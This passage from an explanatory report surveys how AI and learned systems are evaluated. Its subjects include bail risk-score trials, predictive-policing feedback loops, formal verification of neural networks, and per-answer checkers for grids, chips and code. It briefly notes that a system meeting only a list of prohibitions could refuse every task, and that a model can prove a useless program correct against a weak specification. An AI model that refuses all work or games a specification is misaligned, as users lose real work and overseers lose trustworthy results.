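The trial never let the PSA decide alone, but it could still support that conclusion because of how the PSA and the judge disagreed. Among the 943 cases decided without the score, the PSA recommended cash bail in 195 where the judge released the defendant without it. The judge imposed cash bail against the PSA's recommendation in only 89 cases, which are the ambiguous set. Even if the PSA was right in all 89, it made more errors than the judge unless at least 53 of the 195 released defendants misbehaved.

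Kleinberg and colleagues tested a much more flexible model, so this result doesn't refute theirs. The PSA recommendation also combines the risk scores with a county's tolerance for risk, so some of its excess caution may come from that policy rather than the forecast. A trial's result also depends on who takes part. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how the allocation of cases between judges can distort the estimated effect. If one judge who ignores the score hears most of the cases in which it is shown, the trial will provide little evidence about its effect on other judges.

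### When police data feed on themselves

Other systems forecast where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) notes that crime is not randomly distributed, and that a map of past crime already predicts a good deal. But police produce some of the data themselves, because they find certain crimes only where they patrol.

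Suppose two districts have equal crime, but one has 11 recorded offences and the other has 10. Each day, software sends the patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and the officers record one offence there. After 100 days, the records show 111 offences in the first district and 10 in the second. The forecast appears to have come true every day, although actual crime in the two districts was equal throughout.

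In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) studied a milder rule that sends patrols in proportion to past records. They proved that if one district has even slightly more crime, it eventually receives nearly all the patrols. Their remedy gives less weight to offences that officers discover in places they visit often. Adding crimes reported by residents to the records weakens the loop but doesn't remove it if discovered offences still count in full.

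In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied a published crime-forecasting algorithm to drug offences recorded by police in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent officers to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This was a simulation, and drug offences are close to a worst case because police discover most of these offences themselves. Victims report most burglaries and car thefts, so the feedback between patrols and crime records should be weaker for those crimes.

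### Los Angeles, Plainfield and Chicago

The strongest evidence in favour of crime forecasting comes from a field trial in Los Angeles. In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) randomly chose each day whether officers received a map made by an algorithm or by a crime analyst. The officers did not know which kind they had. In tests in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, the areas marked by the algorithm contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as those marked by the analysts. Patrols that followed the algorithm's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent, while patrols that followed the analysts' maps had no significant effect.

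Randomising the maps makes the comparison of forecasts convincing. The 7.4 percent figure is weaker evidence, because it depends on how crime varied with the time officers spent in the boxes, and the researchers did not randomise that time. Finding a significant effect for one method but not the other also doesn't show that their effects differ. Two of the authors, Mohler and Brantingham, had co-founded PredPol, which sold software based on the method. That is a good reason to want an independent repeat, but it doesn't by itself make the result wrong.

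The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) reached a very different conclusion about the same company's product, by then called Geolitica. The reporters checked 23,631 predictions from 2018 for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 of them (under 0.5%) matched a crime of the predicted type that someone later reported.

That number is hard to interpret without a comparison. If boxes of the same size chosen at random would have matched one time in 2,000, the software was up to eight times better than chance. If a local analyst would have matched one time in 100, it was worse than the analyst. Patrols could also have lowered the number by preventing predicted crimes, but a police captain told the reporters that the department had hardly used the predictions, so this effect was probably small. The count does show that an officer sent to one of these boxes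 would almost never have found the predicted crime there, but not whether patrolling the boxes would have reduced crime.

Chicago police tried forecasting which people, rather than which places, were at high risk of involvement in a shooting, and put those people on a list. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared 426 people on an early version of the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The study tested the whole programme, including what officers did with the names, and officers had little guidance on how to use them. Even an accurate list would have produced the same null result if officers had no useful way to respond to it. Despite the matching, the people on the list may also have differed from the comparison group in ways that the records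 missed.

Chicago dropped its list in 2019, and Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020.

### When only a randomised trial will do

Existing records are enough to test a system when it is stricter than its operators, or when operators differ a lot and receive similar cases. But if the forecast itself changes what happens, as with patrols, or if the ambiguous set is large enough to reverse the result, somebody has to vary the decision at random.

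In the worked example, a court could exclude anyone whom a judge considered too dangerous, then release 20 of the 100 disputed defendants at random. If 4 of the 20 reoffended, the 95 percent upper limit on the reoffending rate would be about 40 percent, well below the break-even point of 60 percent. The court could thus learn from 20 releases what it might not learn from 600,000 old cases. The result would apply only to defendants whom judges were willing to include, and the court would have to accept that some of those released might hurt someone.

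Trials of patrols need far more data because the effects are small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 7.4 percent reduction, a trial would need roughly 2,800 crimes under each method, even if crimes occurred independently. A city with ten relevant crimes a day would need about a year and a half. Researchers would also have to count crime in neighbouring streets, since burglars may move there, and account for any deterrent effect that lasts into the next day.

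A successful trial can still mislead a court or police force that expands the programme. Kolesár and colleagues note that releasing many more defendants could weaken deterrence and so increase crime directly. A trial with, say, twenty extra releases would not show this effect, because people considering a crime would not notice so few.

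## Proving properties of a neural network

Road tests, face searches and court records cover only a sample of cases, and a system can fail on cases outside it. *Formal verification* is mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. The set can contain infinitely many inputs, including ones no tester would think to try.

A verification problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a property the outputs must have. For ACAS Xu, the inputs might be all encounters in which an intruder is close and approaching from the left, and the property might be that the network advises a strong right turn. A verification tool treats the whole network as a formula and searches the set for an input whose output violates the property, so it doesn't need to trace the property to particular parameters.

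The search can end in three ways. The tool may find a *counterexample*, an input that breaks the property, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it. It may prove that no such input exists. Or it may run out of time without an answer. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues distinguish complete methods, which give exact answers but scale poorly to large networks, from incomplete ones, which handle larger networks but can raise false alarms.

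### Bounding the output

A very small network shows how the methods work. It computes

*y* = ReLU(*a* + *b*) − ReLU(*a* − *b*),

where *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, as the ACAS Xu networks do in every hidden layer. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that *y* is never negative.

*Bound propagation* uses the ranges of the inputs to compute a range for each later step. The sum *a* + *b* lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The difference *a* − *b* lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(*a* − *b*) lies between 0 and 1. The lowest value these ranges allow for *y* is 0 − 1 = −1, so the engineer has no proof yet.

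The bound is too loose because simple ranges leave out the connection between the two terms. For *y* to equal −1, *a* + *b* would have to be 0 while *a* − *b* was 1, which is impossible.

Better tools keep a formula in *a* and *b* at each step instead of a pair of numbers. If the input *z* of a ReLU can range from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, the output never rises above the straight line *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*). Here *l* is −1 and *u* is 1, so ReLU(*a* − *b*) is at most (*a* − *b* + 1)/2. Therefore

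*y* ≥ *a* + *b* − (*a* − *b* + 1)/2 = *a*/2 + 3*b*/2 − 1/2,

which is never below −1/2. This halves the error but still doesn't prove the property.

### Splitting into cases

When the bounds are inconclusive, *branch and bound* splits the problem into smaller ones and bounds each separately. The best place to split here is at *a* = *b*, where ReLU(*a* − *b*) changes behaviour. If *a* is at least *b*, then *y* = (*a* + *b*) − (*a* − *b*) = 2*b*. If *a* is less than *b*, the second term is zero and *y* = *a* + *b*. Neither 2*b* nor *a* + *b* can be negative, so the property holds.

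A poor choice of split can waste a lot of work. If the tool instead cut the inputs into 10,000 squares with sides of 0.01 and used simple ranges on each, it would prove only that *y* is at least −0.01.

Every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that every known complete method can take exponentially long on some problems. In practice most of the cases never arise, because fixing the sign of one ReLU's input narrows the ranges of others. In the paper's experiments, splitting on about 10 percent of the ReLUs often settled the rest.

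### Handing the problem to a solver

Solver-based methods write the network as a list of constraints, add the negation of the desired property, and search for values that satisfy all of them. If there are none, the property holds. In the small example, the solver would look for values of *a* and *b* that make *y* equal to, say, −0.1.

Reluplex, the tool that Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input. For example, it might start with *a* and *b* at 0, the first ReLU's output at 0 and the second's at 0.1, which gives *y* = −0.1. But the second ReLU's input is 0, so its output should also be 0. Reluplex could fix this by raising *a* to 0.1, but then the first ReLU's output would be wrong. After five attempts to repair the same ReLU, the tool splits the problem into two cases,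 one where that ReLU's input is positive and one where it is negative. Neither case has a solution here, so *y* can't be −0.1.

*Mixed-integer programming* instead gives each ReLU a switch *d* that must be 0 or 1. If the input *z* lies between *l* and *u*, the output *r* must satisfy

*r* ≥ 0, *r* ≥ *z*, *r* ≤ *ud* and *r* ≤ *z* − *l*(1 − *d*).

Setting *d* to 1 forces *r* to equal *z*, and setting it to 0 forces *r* to be zero. A solver can then look for the largest possible value of an output, which helps an engineer find how far the output can exceed a limit.

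Solvers track how terms depend on each other, which simple ranges do not, but each step is slow. Bound propagation gives looser bounds, but it is mostly matrix multiplication, so graphics processors can work on many cases at once. The strongest tools now rely mainly on propagating bounds and splitting the problem into cases, and some also use a solver for smaller networks.

### ACAS Xu in 2017

The ACAS Xu networks were an early prototype that researchers were exploring as a possible replacement for the table, because of concern about how much memory it needed. Switching to networks would create a new problem for certification. Engineers had checked earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network also gives an answer at every point between the simulated ones, and simulations can't rule out a bad answer there.

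Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties. The table shows seven of them.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| "Clear of conflict" scores well when the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
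| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-ranked advisory in similar situations | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| Strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Timed out | |
| After "weak left" with large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

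They proved the other three properties for one network each, in 83 hours. The reported times add up to about ten days.

One counterexample exposed a real fault, an encounter in which the network contradicted the table. There had already been signs of the discrepancy in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network. The developers decided that it was acceptable for the 35 other networks to sometimes rank "clear of conflict" last. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even if the intruder is far away. The developers may have been right, but whether this behaviour is acceptable is a question of validation, which a proof cannot settle.

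### What current tools can settle

Verification tools compete every year on a shared set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It uses bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. A deliberately simple entry that computed bounds without branching settled 46 percent.

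Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including the one about strong turns that Reluplex had failed to settle. Each problem had a time limit of 116 seconds, but the winner often needed only about two. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems in the main track. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The next table gives the winner's results on five kinds of network. A convolutional network applies the same small group of parameters at every position in an image. A transformer, the design behind most language models, learns which parts of the input to combine.

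| Task | Network type | Parameters | Problems | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | Fully connected | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Power-grid operating points | ReLUs plus sines, squares and other functions | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 99% |
| Large photographs | Convolutional | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | Convolutional | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
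| Small photographs | Transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62% |

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the problems for the largest network allow a change to only one pixel, which probably leaves the sign of most ReLU inputs fixed. The transformers are almost 2,000 times smaller, but their operations are harder for tools to bound. The percentages also depend on how the problems were chosen. Both sets of problems that use small photographs exclude those that a basic bounding method could already prove.

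The transformer problems also show that a tool's results need checking. ACT, which came tenth in the main track, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner reported 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers. But the people who made the problems had removed nearly all those with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that declared every network safe would have scored just as well. On another set of problems, the organisers penalised seven of ACT's 72 answers as incorrect.

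Other tools made mistakes too. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require each tool to write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

### The worst case on a power grid

Grid operators regularly have to find the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand without overloading a generator or a line. Neural networks can predict a solution about 100 times faster than an optimiser can calculate one, but a prediction may break a limit. If a generator can produce at most 100 megawatts and the network predicts an output of 103, the violation is 3 megawatts.

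Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, calculated the largest violation of the grid's limits that a neural network could cause for any pattern of demand within a stated range. They wrote the neural network as a mixed-integer program and used a solver to maximise the violation. They used a common simplification of grid physics in which the flow on each line is a linear function of generation and demand, so the line limits could be included in the same program.

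On grids with up to 300 buses (the points where lines, generators and consumers connect), the true worst violation was up to ten times as large as the worst one in the sample data. It occurred at the edge of the range of demand used in training, where the network had examples on only one side. Venzke and colleagues reduced it by training the network on a wider range of demand than it would face in use.

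One shortcut weakens the guarantee. To make the program smaller, they fixed every ReLU that was always on or always off in the training and test data. If one of these ReLUs switches for some demand pattern outside the data, the network the solver analysed is slightly different from the original. So the guarantee is exact only if the operator runs the version with those ReLUs fixed.

More recent work uses the full, nonlinear physics of alternating current. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs. One predicts generator settings, and a separate program then finds the voltages by repeated approximation, which standard bound propagation can't handle. The other predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple algebra then gives the currents and power flows. A tool can therefore check a line using only the voltages at its two ends.

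The team also trained the network to reduce the worst-case violation directly by including it in the loss. For grids of 57 to 793 buses, they report proving how large a violation of each operating limit could be, with little loss of accuracy. Some of these proven worst cases may still exceed the limits. Predicting voltages can produce flows that don't quite match demand, and the team accepts a mismatch of up to 1 percent across the whole system.

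In the competition's 69 grid problems, the task is similarly to determine whether the worst violation stays within a tolerance. The winner proved this for 62 problems and found counterexamples for 6. The problems' makers had set the tolerances so that a simple search would not easily find a counterexample. A proof therefore shows that the violation is bounded, which may not be enough for a real grid.

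### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* gives a weaker guarantee but works with a network of any size. The user makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. The noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Suppose the network answers "stop sign" for a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, and *p* is more than half. The majority answer then stays the same for every change to the original image that is smaller than

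*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability *p*. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

The formula comes from picturing the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the image, so that changing the image moves the whole cloud. The majority is easiest to flip when a flat boundary separates the copies classified as "stop sign" from the rest. If a share *p* of the cloud lies on the "stop sign" side of that boundary, the centre is σΦ⁻¹(*p*) away from it, and the image has to move that far before "stop sign" loses its majority.

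Nobody can run every possible noisy copy, so the user estimates *p* from a sample. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the network labels all 10,000 noisy copies "stop sign". By the rule of three, *p* is at least 0.9997 with 95 percent confidence, so *R* is about 0.86. Unlike ten photographs of the same volunteer, these trials are independent, because the computer draws new noise each time. Requiring 99.9 percent confidence would lower *R* only to 0.80. Testing ten times as many copies with the same result would raise it only to 1.00 at 95 percent confidence.

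A radius of 0.86 allows a large change to one pixel value or a tiny change to all of them. Someone could alter one pixel value by 86 percent of its range without changing the majority answer. But in a large photograph with 150,528 pixel values, a change of the same total size spread evenly would alter each value by only 0.0022, about half of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. The guarantee therefore offers little protection against faint changes to the whole picture.

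Smoothing also requires thousands of times more computation for each answer, and the noise hides details that the network may need. The guarantee applies to the majority answer, not to a single run of the original network.

Two tools in the competition offer another probabilistic guarantee, based on *conformal prediction*. They run the network on a random sample of inputs and calculate a range that should contain the output for a chosen share of new inputs drawn in the same way. This method can also handle larger networks, but it may miss rare violations among the inputs whose outputs fall outside the range.

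### What a proof leaves out

Proofs take more computation as the network or the set of inputs grows. For one ACAS Xu encounter, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in the network's inputs would alter the advisory, and four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, over a thousand times as many as the largest network in the competition. Faster tools may narrow this gap, but they can't check a network against requirements that nobody can write down.

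No formula specifies which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety requirements concern objects and the distances between them, while a camera network receives pixels. Engineers therefore often prove *local robustness* instead. They take a photograph that the network classifies correctly and prove that no small change to its pixels alters the answer. The proof doesn't cover the same pedestrian seen from another angle.

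Another substitute is to describe the images with a second network. In one set of competition problems, a generator network draws a road scene from five numbers, one for the distance to the vehicle ahead and four for the surroundings. The tool checks whether the network being tested reads the distance correctly from every image that the generator can draw from numbers in a given range. The winner proved this in 8 of the 21 problems, found counterexamples in 12 and left one open. An engineer can interpret these inputs, but the proofs cover only scenes that the generator can draw, and real roads may look different.

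Even with a clear formula, a proof covers only the stated inputs and the stated property. Venzke and colleagues assumed that the connections in the grid stay the same, so their guarantee no longer holds when an operator switches a line or a storm brings one down. Boniol and colleagues found that the ACAS Xu networks often give different turn advisories from their table, although tools have proved most of the standard properties for these networks. The properties evidently do little to constrain the networks in those cases. They also concern the advisories rather than the flight, so someone still has to show that aircraft that follow the advisories will miss each other.

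Finally, the arithmetic in the proof may differ from the arithmetic on the device. Most proofs assume exact numbers, but computers round. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't store enough digits. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, while a device that does the subtraction first gets 1. Networks rarely involve such extreme numbers, but they add so many terms that two devices can get slightly different results, which matters if the output is close to a limit.

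Verification tools also round numbers. Katz and colleagues measured the rounding error that accumulated in Reluplex and restarted from the original equations when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Engineers can also allow for rounding on the device by proving a stricter property than they need. If rounding can shift an output by at most 0.001, a proof that the exact output never falls below 0.01 also shows that the device's output is never negative.

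### Making proofs easier

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. *Certified training* calculates bounds on the network's outputs during training and penalises the network when the bounds are too loose to prove the desired property. This usually makes the network less accurate on ordinary inputs. Dolcetti and colleagues cite research that describes the drop in accuracy as drastic.

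Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained this way to classify small photographs into ten classes. When the developers allowed each pixel to change by up to 2/255 of its range, a typical network classified 84 percent of test photographs correctly and could be proved robust on 66 percent. With changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57 and 35 percent. Even for networks trained to be provable, the competition's best tool failed to settle 5 percent of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each. The loss in accuracy seems much smaller for the grid networks of Giraud and colleagues, where training targets a few physical limits instead of every small change to a picture.

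A second approach is to verify only the parts of a system that have clear requirements. In the emergency brake that Vin and colleagues describe, the controller must brake fully whenever the estimated distance to the car ahead falls below a threshold that depends on speed. An engineer can write this rule as a formula and prove that the controller obeys it, without analysing any images. Zheng and colleagues similarly recommend that systems containing large models use proofs for the simple components and tests for the rest. Engineers can also put a small verified safety monitor around a network that is too large to verify.

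This approach is weak because the controller's proof assumes a correct distance. If the camera and the other sensors report 60 metres when the car ahead is 20 metres away, the controller can obey its rule and still not brake. Engineers have to support that assumption with tests or manufacturers' guarantees, so confidence in the whole brake is still limited by the evidence about its sensors. Engineers also have little experience of such proofs in service. *Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and found that few had validated their methods in real-world conditions.

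## Checking each answer instead of the system that produced it

An operator may still be able to check a learned system's answers when the system itself is too large to verify. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, counted about 10¹⁹ ways of combining three substation changes with two line disconnections on one European grid. That is too many to search, but testing one combination against every outage on the planners' list takes fewer than 800 calculations.

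### What the operator needs

To check each answer, the operator needs a specification complete enough that any answer meeting it is acceptable, a checker they have good reason to trust, and time to run the checker before acting. Face search, like bird recognition, has no such specification. A collision-avoidance system may have one, but it has only seconds to act.

Some answers are hard to check alone but easy to check with extra evidence, called a *certificate*. Suppose a town needs 150 megawatts (MW) for an hour. Plant A can supply up to 100 MW at €20 per MW, and plant B up to 100 MW at €50 per MW. An optimiser proposes 100 MW from A and 50 MW from B, which costs €4,500. This plan clearly meets demand, but it is less obvious that no other plan is cheaper.

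The optimiser can attach a short argument that no cheaper plan exists. Buying all 150 MW at €50 each would cost €7,500. Each megawatt from A saves €30, and A has only 100 to sell, so no plan can save more than €3,000. The operator can check this without trusting the optimiser or repeating its search. For problems with linear costs and limits, optimisers produce such arguments, called certificates, as a by-product.

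### The single-outage check

Grid operators already hold their plans to a standard that suits this approach. The single-outage rule, or N-1, requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any one line, transformer or generator.

Suppose three equal lines, each rated at 100 MW, together carry 180 MW between two substations, or 60 MW each. If one fails, the other two carry 90 MW each, so the plan passes. A controller then proposes opening one of the three lines to relieve a bottleneck elsewhere. The remaining two would carry 90 MW each, which is within their ratings, but if one of them failed, the third would have to carry all 180 MW, so this plan fails. A controller that checks only present line loads would not detect the problem.

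When the lines differ, the checker can't just add up their ratings, because power divides between parallel lines according to how easily each one carries it. If the third line carries power half as easily as the others, the three lines take 72, 72 and 36 MW. If one of the better lines fails, the other takes 120 MW and the weak one takes 60 MW. The two remaining lines are rated for 200 MW together, more than they need to carry, but one of them is overloaded. So for every outage, the checker has to run a *power-flow calculation*, which works out the voltages and line flows from the generation, the demand and the connections.

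### Screening what a machine proposes

Learned controllers need this check because researchers mostly score them on other measures. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained a controller that kept a simulated grid of 14 substations running for 98 percent of the time steps, compared with 11 percent for doing nothing. That score doesn't measure whether the grid could have withstood the loss of a line at any given moment. In *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), a similar controller suggests several actions, the software checks how each would affect the grid's ability to withstand a single outage, and a human operator decides.

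Westerbeck and colleagues, two of whom work for the grid company Elia Group, use a genetic algorithm instead of a learned controller, but the screening would be the same for either. Their program first scores plans with a simplified linear model of the grid, which can evaluate over 500,000 plans in three minutes. It then runs full power-flow calculations on the most promising ones, starting with the 20 worst outages to discard bad plans early.

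On one of the two grids that Westerbeck and colleagues tested, only 16.9 percent of the plans that reached this stage passed. A plan could pass by reducing the overloads that outages would cause, without removing them. The best plan cut the total overload from 2,637 to 905 MW, and planners would have to deal with the rest by changing generators' output. A simpler plan left 918 MW, and the researchers expect that operators would prefer it because every extra switching action adds risk.

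In *FLARE*, Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026) measured how much a checker can catch. They had five fairly small language models restore power to simulated local networks after a fault. Before a switch could connect a dead section to a live one, the checker ran a power-flow calculation for the new arrangement, though not for further outages. Over 78,750 runs, it rejected 15,706 actions. When the researchers replayed these actions without the checker, 96.4 percent broke a physical limit. The other 564 rejections were unnecessary, and no action the checker allowed broke a limit.

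The guard kept the network safe, but it did not make the models restore power reliably. Each model matched the best known plan in at least half its runs, but in its worst 5 percent it did little or no better than taking no action. Stronger models would presumably do better. The guard had access to the true state of the simulated network, while the models received incomplete and sometimes false reports. A guard in a real control room would have to estimate the state from measurements, so a faulty sensor could mislead both it and the controller.

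### What grid operators have tried

The most advanced trials leave the decision to people. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that TenneT's recommendation tool, GridOptions, covered eight substations, planned a day ahead and showed that even simple switching could cut line congestion by 10 to 20 percent. Planners at two European operators are testing the Elia Group program. The program has to finish within 15 minutes because Belgian planners aim to settle on a configuration within 30 minutes and German planners take about 45.

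In Japan, neural networks and other learned models recommend voltage settings for the grid in the Nagano region. *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control* (de Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) summarises results from actual operation, in which voltages stayed within target with fewer equipment adjustments. Voltage control is well suited to checking each answer because an operator can measure the result within moments.

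Other grid operators are at an earlier stage. Britain's operator, NESO, recommends in its 2025 study *Network Topology Optimisation* that operators develop a shared tool for control rooms. PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, uses AI to review applications from new power plants. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), rules out autonomous operation of the grid.

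Poor record-keeping is one obstacle to checking answers. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done. Such a record matters more for a forecast or a list of equipment to repair first than for a switching plan, which an engineer can test without knowing how the system produced it.

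### Circuits, layouts and code

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to programs and automatic tests to score them. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips that engineers had already optimised heavily. In a simple invented example, an adder keeps six bits for the sum of two 4-bit numbers. The sum is at most 30, which fits in 5 bits, so the adder can drop the sixth.

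Testing alone can't confirm that such a change is harmless. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying a billion a second would take 585 years. With *equivalence checking*, a tool feeds the same inputs to the old and new circuits and searches for a case in which their outputs differ. If it proves that no such case exists, the new circuit always gives the same outputs as the old one, including any wrong ones. Google's chip designers confirmed that AlphaEvolve's change was correct. The gain was modest because other design software later in the process found the same saving independently.

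Checking an answer does not show whether the system that produced it is better than the alternatives. *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reported that a learned system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human designers. Engineers can check a layout for illegal overlaps and for signals that arrive too late, but the dispute that followed was about how the system compared with other methods. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried to reproduce the method in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) and found that older methods often did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had not first trained the system on other chips, as the original team had, and had used much less computing power.

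The reply gives good reason not to treat the critics' experiment as a test of what Google ran. But much of Google's own evidence comes from confidential chip designs, so outsiders can't reproduce those results. A company deciding whether to buy the system has to consider this dispute, while one that only wants a working layout can just check the layout.

For software, the strongest check is a proof that the code meets a written specification. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) provides good evidence that such proofs work. The researchers used randomly generated programs to test compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, and found errors in every compiler they tried. In one called CompCert, about six years of processor time turned up errors only in the parts that its makers had not proved correct.

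Language models can now write both the code and the proof, which makes the specification the weak point. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list, or always returns 1, 2, 3, meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. In *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that the best general-purpose model they tested wrote a sound and complete specification for only about half of their programming tasks. It proved fewer than 5 percent of its programs correct in one attempt. Models have since become far better at proofs, but they can still prove the empty-list program correct if the specification requires only ascending order.

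Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, makes a similar point about systems that act. If the specification only lists forbidden behaviour, a system that refuses every task satisfies it. Gopinath therefore wants two specifications, one for what the system may do and another for what it must be able to do. A grid checker that only prohibits overloads would accept a blackout, since lines that carry no power are never overloaded.

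### Fast substitutes for physics simulation

Engineers also train networks to predict the result of a slow physics simulation, such as the flow of air over a wing. The usual simulation divides space into small cells and solves equations that link each cell to its neighbours. An engineer can check a predicted solution by substituting it into those equations and measuring the *residual*, the amount by which the two sides differ. Solving a general set of 10,000 linear equations by standard elimination takes about 670 billion arithmetic operations, while this check takes about 200 million.

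A small residual does not always mean a small error. Consider the equations

*x* + *y* = 2 and *x* + 1.0001*y* = 2.0001.

The solution is *x* = 1, *y* = 1. A network that answers *x* = 2, *y* = 0 satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by only 0.0001, yet both of its values are wrong by 1. This happens because the two equations are nearly the same, so very different answers can come close to satisfying both. Engineers can calculate how much a set of equations magnifies errors, or compare the network's answers with the full solver's on a sample of cases.

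A network could match its solver exactly and still get the drag of a real wing wrong, because the equations for air usually include an approximate model of turbulence. Only a wind tunnel or a flight test can reveal this error. Weather forecasts are easier to test against reality, because they can be compared with the actual weather every day. *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) compared a network's ten-day forecasts with records of the weather that followed. The network did better than the leading conventional system on 90 percent of 1,380 measures.

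Claims about speed need checking too. *Weak Baselines and Reporting Biases Lead to Overoptimism in Machine Learning for Fluid-Related Partial Differential Equations* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method. Of these, 60 used a weak version of the standard method for the comparison.

A safer arrangement keeps the solver and uses learning to prepare its inputs. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe their company's system, in which learned models help set up airflow simulations and a conventional solver runs them. On unfamiliar aircraft shapes, the share of simulations that converged rose from under 1 percent to 74 percent. Convergence means only that the solver's numbers stopped changing much, so the increase shows that the setups were workable, not that the predicted airflow was right.

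### When the answer is a proof

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45 percent of the papers (about 325) came with checkable proof code.

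Lean is a language for stating theorems and proofs so precisely that a small program, its kernel, can check every step. If a proof passes, a reader doesn't have to follow the argument or know anything about the model that wrote it. This is an extreme case of a weaker party relying on a stronger one, since some of these proofs would take specialists months to read.

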